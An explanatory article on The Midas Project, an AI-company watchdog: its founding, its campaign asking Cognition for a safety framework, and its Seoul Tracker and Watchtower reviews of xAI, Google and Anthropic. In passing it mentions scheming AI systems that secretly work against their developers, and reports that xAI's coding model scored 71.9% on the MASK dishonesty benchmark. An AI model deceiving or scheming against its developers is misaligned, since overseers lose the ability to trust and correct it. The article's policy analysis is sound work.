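# The Midas Project: its founding in 2024 and its first campaigns on AI companies' safety policies

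## Who founded The Midas Project, and how was it meant to work?

The Midas Project is a small US nonprofit that tracks what AI companies do about safety and runs public campaigns against the ones it thinks are doing too little. Tyler Johnston, who came from animal advocacy, founded it in early 2024. Most people who take part in its campaigns are volunteers. Its first, fairly narrow aim was to get companies with risky AI products to publish a policy on how they would check those products for danger.

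Such a policy is usually called a safety framework, though companies also use "responsible scaling policy" and "frontier safety policy". It describes which dangerous capabilities a company tests its models for and what the company will do if it finds them. For example, a company might test whether a model can give real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon, and commit in advance to stronger safeguards, or to withholding the model, if it can. The level of danger that triggers the commitment is called a risk threshold, or "red line". Setting it early matters because a company with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to decide that the danger is tolerable.

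In early 2024, only a few developers had a safety framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI published a draft that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. No US law required developers to publish one. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report safety-test results to the government, but not to publish a framework.

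Johnston had worked at The Humane League, which campaigns for food companies to treat farm animals better, and at the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to conventional meat. He was also a volunteer and board member at PauseAI, a group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems.

The Midas Project takes its name from a comparison that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell have both drawn between advanced AI and King Midas. In the legend, Midas wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold. His wish is granted literally, and he can no longer eat, drink or touch his family. The worry is that a powerful AI system would pursue a badly specified goal just as literally. On its website, The Midas Project also applies the story to AI companies, which it says are chasing wealth and power before anyone has settled how to keep the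 technology in line with human values.

### The argument for public pressure

The Midas Project launched on 13 June 2024, when Johnston (2024) introduced it in *Announcing The Midas Project* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. He argued that the risks from AI are at least partly a market failure, meaning that companies and customers each respond sensibly to their own situation and the outcome is still bad. In his view, AI companies are in an arms race, and even the most safety-minded have to cut corners to stay in it. Consumers broadly agree that the risks are serious and that the industry should slow down, but this belief has little to do with their everyday experience of AI products. They also lack a Schelling point, an obvious option that people can converge on without arranging it beforehand. A customer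 who would favour the more careful company has no clear way to do so, and no reason to expect others to do it at the same time.

Regulation is the textbook remedy, and Johnston called it the most promising. But governments were moving too slowly, and even a quick government would not have known exactly what to require, because the field was too young for anyone to say which guardrails would prove most useful. That left voluntary measures, which would ideally lead companies to compete for public trust by being more careful than their rivals. The incentives did not yet encourage this, and The Midas Project proposed to change them by calling on the least responsible companies to catch up with the rest of the industry.

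If nobody knows which guardrails work, it is hard to say which policy campaigners should demand. Johnston in effect asked for very little. He described risk evaluation before release as "the bare minimum" for a company making autonomous coding agents. He also called an evaluation-based safety policy the industry standard, though in June 2024 that standard was still mostly a promise. Sixteen companies had pledged at a summit in Seoul the month before to publish safety frameworks, and most had not yet written them.

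The Midas Project cited genetically modified crops and nuclear power as evidence that public advocacy can beat large financial incentives. Activists helped keep both from spreading widely in the twentieth century. Johnston thought those movements had gone further than was good for society. He did not expect the AI safety movement to repeat the mistake, mostly because he regards AI as a uniquely dangerous technology, but he left that for history to judge. The movements are odd precedents for his purpose, because the opponents of nuclear power wanted less of it, and a campaign that can stop a technology may be much worse at getting a company to write a good testing policy.

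### The cage-free model

A closer precedent was the campaign against battery cages, the small wire cages in which egg producers keep laying hens. Groups such as The Humane League and Mercy For Animals threatened to expose individual food companies for falling short of their customers' expectations, and asked them to pledge to go cage-free. People already disapproved of the cages, so the campaigners only had to connect that disapproval with the eggs at the local fast-food chain. According to The Midas Project, virtually all US food companies eventually made the pledge.

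This is a pressure campaign, in which campaigners name one company, make a specific demand and continue until the company meets it or they give up. Johnston suggested that the target is whichever institution could end the campaign by meeting the demand.

The order of targets matters too. Animal groups, he wrote, began by getting local restaurants to stop serving foie gras and worked up to getting McDonald's to phase out eggs from caged hens nationwide. He meant to do the same, only faster, because he thought there was less time. Campaigns against larger companies probably need more resources, and the developers of the most powerful models are among the biggest companies in the world. So he started with Cognition, a young maker of coding agents, and hoped to build support and a reputation before taking on larger companies.

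Johnston conceded in a footnote that the extent to which companies would fulfil their cage-free pledges "remains an open question", but he still rated the campaigns among the most cost-effective things the animal movement had done. A fellow forum member suspected that corporate campaigns were no longer particularly effective, and dated the change in the United States to around 2017. Johnston asked whether this suspicion came from doubts that companies would fulfil their pledges.

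The gap between pledge and practice is, if anything, a bigger problem for AI. An egg pledge has a plain meaning, and an outsider with purchasing records could check it. But an AI company can publish a safety framework so vague that almost any conduct would satisfy it, and the tests the framework promises take place inside the company.

A commenter on the announcement said that, as far as they knew, animal campaigns had influenced only companies that sell to the public, whereas coding agents are sold mostly to other businesses. The commenter also thought AI companies would probably worry less about their public image than about losing staff to competitors or facing new regulation, so it might make more sense to address employees, policymakers and investors.

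Johnston accepted the advice about employees but disputed the premise. He said animal groups had done best in food service, among firms that run canteens for hospitals and universities. These firms have few customers, each with a contract worth millions, so the prospect of losing one is especially threatening. He added that Chicken Watch, a tracker of animal-welfare pledges, then listed 586 commitments from food manufacturers and 60 from distributors, some of which sell only to other businesses. The commenter conceded the point.

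Despite the concession, the exchange leaves part of the question open. It shows that campaigners can put pressure on a supplier through its business customers, but a university cares about its caterer's eggs because its students do. The same approach would work on the maker of a coding agent only if the firms that buy the agent cared about dangerous-capability testing, or answered to people who did, and in 2024 there was little sign of either.

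### Between dismissal and a moratorium

Johnston saw a gap in AI activism. Some activists dismissed company self-regulation and treated safety frameworks as "safety washing", a way to look responsible without giving anything up. Others made all-or-nothing demands, such as a global moratorium on AI development. The Midas Project wanted targeted, incremental change at individual companies. Johnston, who sat on PauseAI's board, did not present this as a rejection of calls for a moratorium. The most similar group was Accountable Tech, which ran the same kind of campaign about more immediate harms and worked with The Midas Project on one about political deepfakes. According to The Midas Project, almost nobody was using this method against catastrophic risks. The one partial exception it named was Control AI, whose strategy Johnston thought was pushing corporate incentives in the wrong direction.

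Getting companies to make promises helps only if they keep them. Johnston responded to this objection in a long comment on another forum post, whose writers had argued that companies chase profit and will discard their safety frameworks once these become inconvenient. He disclosed that he was by then working for an organisation that campaigned for such policies, and called the claim far too strong. He argued that a company that drops a public commitment looks hypocritical to regulators, staff and business partners, and that large bureaucracies find it easy to create teams and procedures but hard to get rid of them. A company that had used its safety practices to sell a product or win over investors might also face claims of deceptive advertising or even fraud if it abandoned them, though he had no examples to hand and told readers to treat this argument with caution. He also drew a comparison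 with climate pledges. Nobody forces Apple to make its supply chain carbon-neutral by 2030, but he thought there was a good chance that it would do so and still lead its market.

He also agreed that frameworks are easy to discard, and that this is a reason to want binding law, or at least to treat frameworks as one fallible safeguard among several. He admitted that no company had yet faced public or political scrutiny for having a poor framework or none at all. That is a large admission, because his whole approach depends on such scrutiny, which he had set out to create.

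Johnston sounded less hopeful by February 2025, when the deadline for the Seoul promises arrived. He wrote that many people expected safety frameworks to set off a race to the top, but "I don't sense much urgency or rigor here."

### Money and staff

In a funding appeal on Manifund, a website where charitable projects raise money, The Midas Project reported that it had run on less than $25,000 since starting in the summer of 2024. It had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants, enough for roughly a year at that scale. Its largest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grantmaker that supports work on long-term risks to humanity. Johnston was seeking another $119,000, the rest of what he had asked SFF for, which implies an original request of $150,000. He did not know why SFF had granted only part of it.

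According to the June announcement, tax-exempt status was still pending. According to the appeal, approval as a 501(c)(3), the US legal category for charities, came the week it was written. The appeal is undated, but Johnston wrote of the summer as past and of 2025 as next year, so the approval must have come in the later part of 2024. The timing mattered for fundraising because most mainstream foundations require the status before considering a grant.

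Some institutional funders had told Johnston that such adversarial work carried too much reputational and legal risk for them, so the group relied on individual donors. He also saw a risk that the campaigns might polarise staff at AI companies and put them off safety concerns. He suspected that companies do not take the threat to their reputation seriously until a pressure campaign reaches a critical mass. If so, a one-person campaign might achieve close to nothing however well he ran it. He wrote that he would rather wind the organisation down than run it at its 2024 size indefinitely.

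At the time of the appeal, he was the only full-time employee. He wanted to use new money to hire first a co-founder or programme director, then a full-time campaigner, and he estimated that as little as $30,000 more would pay for a second full-time post. About a year later, in October 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025), an article in The Verge, called him the group's "founder and sole employee".

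### Who was behind it?

The first person to comment on the June announcement had searched the group's website for its staff, backers and legal form, and found none of them. The commenter argued that an organisation that asks the public to distrust a company needs to be trusted itself, and that as far as anyone could tell, this one might be a competitor of its target.

Johnston replied that he had signed the post as founder and executive director, and that annual filings would disclose details of the group's funding and leadership. He wrote that advocacy groups such as Greenpeace commonly have no team page, and that he wanted to protect contributors from powerful enemies, or just angry technology enthusiasts on Twitter. A commenter responded that his examples were large, long-established organisations, that anyone hostile could find him in a minute, and that policymakers would want to know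 who paid for the work.

The critics had the stronger argument here. US law lets a charity keep its donors' names out of the public version of its tax return, and a charity that normally takes in $50,000 a year or less can file a short electronic notice without accounts. A suspicious reader might therefore have learned almost nothing from the filings of a group this size about who was funding it.

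The Midas Project has since stated on its Every.org donation page that it accepts no direct corporate contributions from companies in the industries it monitors, and none from their leaders. But the suspicion raised in the forum thread persisted. In 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas to The Midas Project and other nonprofit critics. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI's legal strategy appeared to rest on the idea that large competitors might have backed or coordinated these groups.

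## What did the first campaign ask of Cognition, and what did it get?

Cognition makes Devin, a coding agent that works through software tasks largely by itself, browsing the web and writing and running code. When Cognition introduced Devin in early 2024, it had a small team and a customer waitlist. By June it had raised hundreds of millions of dollars, and investors valued it at $2 billion. Johnston dated Cognition's founding to late 2023, though the company's *Do it all with Devin* (2026) gives the year as 2024.

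Johnston referred readers to the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz for an account of what Devin could do. *Breakthrough in AI agents*, a forum post summarising Mowshowitz's article, lists several worries about such agents. They need access to sensitive data and the freedom to run any code, and fully automated software engineering might let AI systems improve themselves. Mowshowitz's article relied partly on Cognition's marketing, which turned out to be misleading, and he published an update. Johnston acknowledged this in a footnote but wrote that the "smart consensus" was still that Devin was very capable and high-risk. He cited no test results for that, and the purpose of the campaign was to get Cognition to run the tests.

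The Midas Project could not find a safety policy of any kind from Cognition, or an announcement that one was coming. It emailed the company to ask and got no reply. So it urged the public to ask Cognition directly, "How will you ensure your product is safe?"

### The demand

The campaign formally demanded that Cognition adopt an "industry-standard evaluation-based safety policy", or safety framework. That August, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the existing frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. According to the report, developers promised to test their models for dangers such as cyberattacks. They also promised that as a model got close to a threshold, they would protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and add safeguards to the released product.

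This template fits Cognition badly. The AI Agent Index, a public database of AI agents, records that Devin runs on various underlying models, and a company that uses another developer's model has no weights to protect. Cognition could still have tested the finished agent. A model that can run code, read the errors and try again may be able to do things that it cannot do in a chat window, and its developer may never have tested it in that form. Cognition could also have said which results would make it delay a release or turn customers away. The launch post did not specify which dangers to test for or which results should stop a release, so Cognition would have had to work out for itself what an industry standard meant for a company of its kind.

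Supporters could sign a petition, share the campaign on Twitter or pick up tasks from an online "action hub". Johnston recommended one of these tasks, emailing and phoning particular stakeholders, to a volunteer who had no social media accounts. He said there was no minimum commitment and a few minutes a week could help. By late 2024, The Midas Project counted about 60 users on its activism platform.

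### Why Cognition?

When a commenter asked how he had picked the target, Johnston said that Cognition was making a high-risk system, was far behind on safety, and was "small enough that they can't afford to ignore this". He added that he wanted to win these campaigns and did not plan to let up until he had.

The claim about size looks the weakest of the three, because campaigners need a target that is easy to hurt, and small companies aren't always. A restaurant that serves foie gras, an early target of the animal movement, depends on local diners and can lose them quickly. Cognition had few employees, but it also had plenty of investors' money and more would-be customers than it could serve, so a bad week on Twitter would not have hurt it much.

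The commenter who had asked the question thought The Midas Project should have targeted the companies that train foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which products like Devin run. As far as the commenter knew, Cognition was a "wrapper" company that built scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, around other companies' models, and perhaps did some extra training using less than about 1% of the original computing power. The commenter expected much of the danger from scheming AI systems, which secretly work against their developers, to come from models that the big developers use internally for their own AI research. The commenter thought wrapper companies working on tasks relevant to that research would probably be bought or become irrelevant, because the developers would want to build such agents themselves. The commenter also doubted that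 anyone could say whether faster progress on scaffolding was good or bad for safety.

Johnston basically agreed that foundation model developers mattered more, and he had not thought much about the scaffolding point. He defended the choice on practical grounds, saying that a new group has to start with a smaller target. He said The Midas Project was already doing some work on OpenAI, though not on the scale of this campaign.

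The forecast about wrappers has so far proved wrong for Cognition. In December 2026, Cognition (2026) announced that it had raised over $3 billion at a valuation of $78 billion, up from $48 billion in September, and that its revenue was running at more than $1.4 billion a year. Its customers include Goldman Sachs, NASA and the US Navy. A safety framework adopted in 2024 would now cover a very widely used product, which is a better reason for targeting Cognition than any Johnston gave at the time. If he was right that larger companies are harder to move, Cognition is also a far harder target now than when it was valued at $2 billion.

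None of this answers the commenter's main point, that the most serious risks come from the companies that train the models. Even a perfect framework at Cognition would not have changed what OpenAI or Google did with unreleased models internally. Johnston never claimed otherwise. He was treating the Cognition campaign as practice, which is worthwhile if it teaches the campaigners something or gets the next company to take them seriously.

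### Could business customers apply the pressure?

The other serious objection was that a company selling to businesses has little reason to care what the public thinks. Johnston had answered by pointing to the animal movement's record with canteen operators and food manufacturers. The critic at first suggested that the real target in those campaigns was the hospital or university, which does deal with the public. Johnston replied that campaigners name the catering company and that only the catering company can meet the demand. One of their methods is to tell its customers about the problem, as The Humane League did with a guide to foodservice providers aimed at public institutions. In his view, companies that sell to businesses are "just one degree removed from" public opinion. He also cited Perdue Farms, a large chicken producer, as a clear case of a business supplier making a welfare pledge.

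The critic gave way on this but did not withdraw the advice to concentrate on employees, regulators and investors.

Johnston's argument depends on large customers who can threaten to leave. Cognition was still building up its business in June 2024, but it has such customers now. According to Cognition, the bank Citi has deployed Devin across 14,000 engineers. A bank of that size could insist on almost any document from a supplier, but it would most likely ask whether Devin keeps the bank's own code and data safe, rather than whether Devin could help a stranger attack non-customers, who are the most likely victims of a dangerous coding agent.

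### What Cognition published

In its 2024 funding appeal, The Midas Project wrote that the campaign had not yet been strong enough but had drawn "some response from the company, namely the release of an acceptable use policy". The changelog in Cognition's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) dates the first version to 4 September 2024, twelve weeks after the campaign began.

An acceptable use policy sets rules for customers. Under the current version, from January 2026, they may not use Cognition's products to create malicious code, distribute malware, attempt phishing, launch denial-of-service attacks or build a competing product. Cognition may monitor usage, suspend an account without notice and report a breach to the authorities. It encourages customers to have people review the code its products write. The 2024 text was probably similar, since the changelog lists only two revisions, which added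 information about third parties' policies and extended coverage to more of Cognition's products.

The policy has some value, since a company that bans malware and watches for it can cut off a customer who tries to write some. But The Midas Project had asked for a commitment from Cognition, and nearly all the policy's obligations fall on the user. It doesn't require Cognition to find out how good Devin is at writing malware, before or after release. It sets no capability threshold and describes no result that would make Cognition hold a product back. It also does little about an agent that causes damage without anyone intending it, beyond advising people to check the code.

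It is doubtful that the campaign caused even this much. Only the campaigners have drawn the connection, and the policy doesn't mention them. The timing is consistent with their account, but also with other explanations. Software companies routinely publish rules of this kind, especially when they want large business customers. On 5 September, the day after the policy appeared, Cognition published a product update that advertised better support for "enterprise security requirements". A company preparing to sell to banks would have needed an acceptable use policy with or without a petition. The emails and calls may have led Cognition to publish the policy sooner, but there is no public evidence that they did.

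Cognition does not appear to have published a policy on testing for dangerous capabilities since then. A week after the product update, it wrote about how it evaluates coding agents, but only covered how well OpenAI's new o1 models handled coding tasks with Devin. Cognition's *Report a Security Vulnerability* (2025) gives outsiders an address for reporting flaws in the company's products and lists the details to include. This is ordinary good practice, but it concerns weaknesses in Devin, not harm that someone could do with it. The AI Agent Index marks Devin's monitoring and shutdown procedures as unknown. It also lists no customer or usage restrictions, so the entry may be older than Cognition's acceptable use policy, or its compilers may have missed the policy or not counted it.

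The missing tests matter more in 2026 than they did in 2024. In its December announcement, Cognition wrote that models "have become extraordinarily capable at finding vulnerabilities, and attackers know it", and said that roughly 20% of Devin sessions now involve security work. It named securing the world's software as one of two priorities for its new funding and said it was rapidly expanding its security team. An agent that finds vulnerabilities for software owners to fix can also find them for attackers, and safety frameworks commonly test for cyberattack capability.

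### Johnston's own verdict

In the appeal, The Midas Project told donors that the strongest argument against funding it was probably "the weak track record from our first campaign", along with the risk of putting AI companies' staff off safety concerns. It had no strong record of causing important changes in how AI companies govern themselves or evaluate risks. Johnston blamed the group's reputation and programmes, which were not yet strong enough to influence these companies. He repeated his view that a campaign needs a critical mass before a company takes the threat seriously. He still thought the group had laid a decent foundation, comparable to what other new organisations had managed on ten times the budget. If there were no signs of clear impact at some point, he would consider closing the group or moving to related issues and strategies.

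The critical-mass explanation is plausible, but the Cognition campaign cannot confirm it, because with 60 participants a method that needs more people would fail in the same way as one that never works. The explanation also fits awkwardly with Johnston's reason for choosing Cognition, which was that he thought the company was too small to ignore even a new group.

He worried about staff and had welcomed the forum critic's advice to reach out to them. But engineers who learn from a hostile campaign that outsiders consider their employer reckless might press for a safety policy, or they might decide that safety advocates are the enemy. There is no sign that either happened at Cognition.

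Johnston was similarly frank when the Effective Altruism Forum held a vote on how to divide a pot of donations. He ranked The Midas Project first on his own ballot, which he admitted felt "a bit icky", but wrote that its track record was no stronger than those of many other candidates. He thought voters would undervalue it because they knew little about it and because most of its value was speculative and "heavy-tailed", meaning that it depended on a small chance of a very large success.

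### The deepfake campaign

The Midas Project also put its name to a much larger effort in 2024 to get social media platforms to deal with political deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI). In August, Accountable Tech, a US group that campaigns against the harms of large technology companies, sent an open letter to the heads of Meta, Snap, TikTok, YouTube and X. The signers cited robocalls in New Hampshire that imitated President Biden's voice, and a fake video of Vice President Kamala Harris that Elon Musk had promoted. They asked the platforms to detect and moderate deceptive deepfakes of candidates and election officials before the November presidential election, to label AI-generated political content, and to give researchers access to data on how the fakes spread. They wanted similar protection for other democracies voting later in the year.

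According to its funding appeal, The Midas Project "cosigned" a campaign on this subject and collaborated on it with Accountable Tech. The Midas Project is not among the 40 signers of the August letter, which include Greenpeace USA, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute. It may have joined later. In early October, Accountable Tech (2024) announced a new campaign website called No Deepfakes for Democracy, and a group could have added its name there. But *The Rising Threat of Deepfakes* (Juarez, 2024), an Accountable Tech staff post from 18 October, still put the coalition at 40 groups and did not list them. The Midas Project's own appeal is therefore the only evidence that it took part, and it is unclear what it contributed.

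The platforms were in some ways a better target than Cognition. They deal directly with the public, voters could see the fakes, and the election gave the demand a deadline. The coalition also had far more influence than a one-person nonprofit. Even so, less than three weeks before the vote, Juarez complained that many technology companies had been slow to act. She counted more than ten viral deepfakes about the US election since January, which together had reached over 140 million viewers.

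## How did The Midas Project check whether companies kept their promises?

Alongside its campaigns, The Midas Project began monitoring what AI companies did with their existing safety policies. In its 2024 funding appeal, it listed "an AI safety change monitoring platform" among the year's work. This was probably an early form of Watchtower, its public log of changes to companies' safety policies and of alleged breaches, though the appeal doesn't use that name.

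Companies can edit their websites at any time and have no particular reason to announce that they have removed a promise. By early March 2025, The Midas Project had noticed that Anthropic's site no longer carried the commitments that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and others made to the Biden administration in July 2023. These included security testing before release and investment in cybersecurity. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that the company still intended to honour them. The Midas Project's log could show only that the text had changed, not whether Anthropic was still keeping the commitments.

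### What the companies promised in Seoul

The group's largest check covered the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen organisations signed, but Cognition did not. Nine of the signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu AI from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

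Under the official text, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The first part of the text contains five undertakings:

- to assess the risks of its most advanced models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training;
- to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it, and to explain how it chose them;
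- to describe the safeguards that will keep risks below those thresholds;
- to say what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, which in the extreme case means not developing or deploying the model at all;
- to keep investing in its ability to do the other four.

The rest of the text covers accountability inside the company and openness towards outsiders, with an exception for some commercially sensitive or dangerous information.

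The commitments were voluntary, and the text set no penalty for breaking them and gave nobody the job of checking compliance. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from the same month, called them close to the best one could hope for. It also complained that people paid almost no attention to what existing frameworks said or whether companies followed them. According to the post, the usual view was simply that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety plans and other companies didn't.

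### The report card

Johnston published the Seoul Tracker on the day the Paris summit opened. It covers the sixteen original signatories, not the four companies that joined later. On its home page, The Midas Project says the tracker assesses "five key components", most likely the five undertakings listed above. The tracker sorts companies by whether they fulfilled, partially fulfilled or did not fulfill the commitments, and it gives letter grades for quality.

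Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025) announced in a press release that ten of the sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitments. Six got an F, and Anthropic got the best grade, a B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, reports that six companies had met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

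The figure of ten therefore includes both companies that had published no framework and companies whose frameworks fell short. METR's *Common Elements* (2025), published that March, lists twelve companies with a framework, ten of them original signatories. That leaves IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI without one, which matches the tracker's count of six. The Midas Project also named Meta and xAI among the ten, though both had published something, so they were presumably partial cases. Anyone can confirm that a company has published no framework, but whether Meta's covers every component is a matter of judgement.

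A company could fulfil the commitments and still get a mediocre grade, because the Seoul text called for risk thresholds without specifying how precise they had to be. The press release described the thresholds across all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, as vague and incomplete, but gave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic some credit for addressing serious risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

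Johnston told readers not to take the grades too seriously. He described them as "one opinionated take" on what the policies said and, where there was evidence, how companies carried them out, and he invited corrections. He found both compliance and quality much worse than he had hoped. He thought the policies differed mostly in how vague they were, though he had heard the argument that companies would try out different safety practices and lawmakers could then adopt the best.

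Two disclaimers particularly bothered Johnston. Meta promised to protect dangerous models from theft only as far as this was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Johnston wrote that with a disclaimer like that, a company might as well promise a million dollars to anyone who asks. Google wrote that whether it adopted its framework's measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Johnston asked sarcastically whether he had missed a passage in the Seoul text that excused companies whose competitors were doing worse.

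Google's disclaimer is easier to defend than Meta's. If one company guards its model and a rival leaves an equally dangerous one unprotected, a thief will go to the rival, and the first company's spending will have protected almost nobody. Google gave roughly this reason. But if every company adds the same condition, each can wait for the others, which a joint pledge is meant to prevent. Johnston accepted that a public statement of intent has some value and might help lawmakers later, but he wanted companies to label it as a statement of intent.

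### xAI and the 50% limit

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a document ready for the February deadline, but only a draft. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article in The Midas Project's newsletter, writes that it consisted largely of placeholders. xAI gave itself until 10 May to publish a final version and missed that date too. The Midas Project noticed, and the press picked up the story, including Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. In July, xAI released its Grok 4 model, still without a finished framework and, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, without a safety report either.

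xAI published its finished framework on 20 August 2025, and parts of it were unusually specific. Before deployment, xAI (2025) required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

This second limit is very lax, since a model that lies in 49% of the test cases would pass. xAI did not explain why it chose one in two, although the Seoul commitments call for an explanation of each threshold. But because the limit was a number, outsiders could check whether xAI met it, as long as the company published its test results.

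A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9% on MASK. According to Gallagher, xAI justified this by saying that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. She replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding agents do.

The Midas Project had good grounds for its complaint, although xAI's framework allowed for exceptions. Gallagher writes that a model above the limit "cannot be deployed", which makes the rule sound firmer than it was. At the end of the framework, xAI wrote that for a particular "modality and/or type of release" the benefits of deployment might outweigh the risks that a benchmark had identified. A coding model could fit that description, but xAI's example was quite different. It was a model with dangerous hacking abilities, released only to trusted parties because it would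 help defenders more than attackers. The passage on dishonesty made no exception for coding models, and xAI reportedly argued that the limit did not apply, rather than that the benefits outweighed the risk.

Gallagher gives 49% for a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, which would put it just within the limit. She calls this an "honesty rate", but the comparison with the limit only makes sense if she means dishonesty.

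xAI kept both limits in its next framework, which xAI (2025) dated 30 December and wrote to comply with SB 53, California's new law on safety frameworks. Both are missing from the version that xAI (2026) brought into effect on 30 June 2026. It doesn't mention MASK or name any other benchmark. Some of the new wording is stricter on paper. Safety evaluations are now a precondition for public release, and xAI will proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. But the framework doesn't say what level of risk is acceptable, so an outsider would find it very hard to show that xAI had broken the rule.

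xAI drew criticism because it had published a number, and a company that never publishes one can't be faulted in the same way. There is no evidence that criticism led xAI to drop the limits, and much of the new framework borrows its terms from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But if watchdogs mostly catch companies that make specific promises, other companies have a reason to stay vague. The Seoul Tracker partly offsets this by also marking companies down for vagueness.

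The Midas Project has since taken the matter to investors, one of the audiences a critic had recommended to Johnston in 2024. WIRED reported that the group had signed a letter about xAI's safety record as SpaceX, which had bought xAI, prepared to go public. The letter argued that this record could complicate how investors see the combined company.

### How the tracker compares with other scorecards

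METR, one of several other organisations that assess the same companies, keeps a list of published policies and describes their contents without grading them. In its December 2025 update, METR found conditions for halting in eight of the twelve policies. The Seoul text required every signatory to say when it would stop, so METR's count supports the view in the tracker that a company can publish a framework without fulfilling the commitments.

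SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would have scored only 54%. That was triple the median, so the median must have been about 18%. SaferAI's main criticism was that the commitments were so vague that readers could not easily predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word.

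The latest comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), grades companies on technical research and governance as well as their frameworks. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments, failed. xAI had dropped from fourth place to seventh.

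The assessors broadly agree. Anthropic came top in both the tracker and the index, Mistral did badly in both, and no assessor thinks even the best company deserves a high mark. Their agreement is limited evidence of how the companies behave, because they all rely heavily on the same public documents and have similar ideas about what a good framework contains. They might agree just as closely if the documents had little to do with what happens inside the companies. A careless company with a good policy writer could outscore a careful one with a badly written framework.

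The Future of Life Institute tries to address this by sending companies a survey of 34 questions on whistleblowing, outside testing before release, the use of models inside the company, and safety practices and teams. The survey collects information that no framework contains, but the companies supply the answers themselves.

Grades also go out of date quickly. Google DeepMind replaced its framework in February and September 2025, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Version 3.1 followed in April 2026. A grade from the Paris summit is therefore for a version that Google has since replaced twice.

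### Watchtower on Google and Anthropic

Watchtower tries to assess companies' conduct more directly by comparing a company's releases with what its framework required at the time. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports that The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any such evaluations.

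A Google spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run more safety evaluations, which confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a document that describes a model and its testing. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, and that people had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor.

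That may be right, but she infers it from the timing. The jump in the score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same underlying model can do much better in a mode that spends more computing power on each answer. Google's two answers are also compatible, since a company can run extra tests without publishing them. But the framework's condition was about performance, which had plainly risen whether or not the underlying model had changed. Only Google's second answer addressed that, and outsiders could not check it.

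In Anthropic's case, Watchtower mainly objects that the company changed its rules. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its existing Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the new framework as much thinner than the policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed the most important one, the commitment to pause if it could not meet its own safety standards.

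Anthropic defended the change. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME, as quoted by Futurism, that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result.

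Karnofsky's point is serious. If crossing a threshold means a ruinous pause, the people who run the tests have a strong incentive to find that the model hasn't crossed it, and a softer rule might produce more honest results. But companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The commitments let them change their approach if they explained why in public, as Anthropic did, but the promise seems to mean little if it holds only when competitors also stop. Kaplan's argument resembles the disclaimer in Google's framework that Johnston had mocked a year earlier. Axios reports that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pause commitments.

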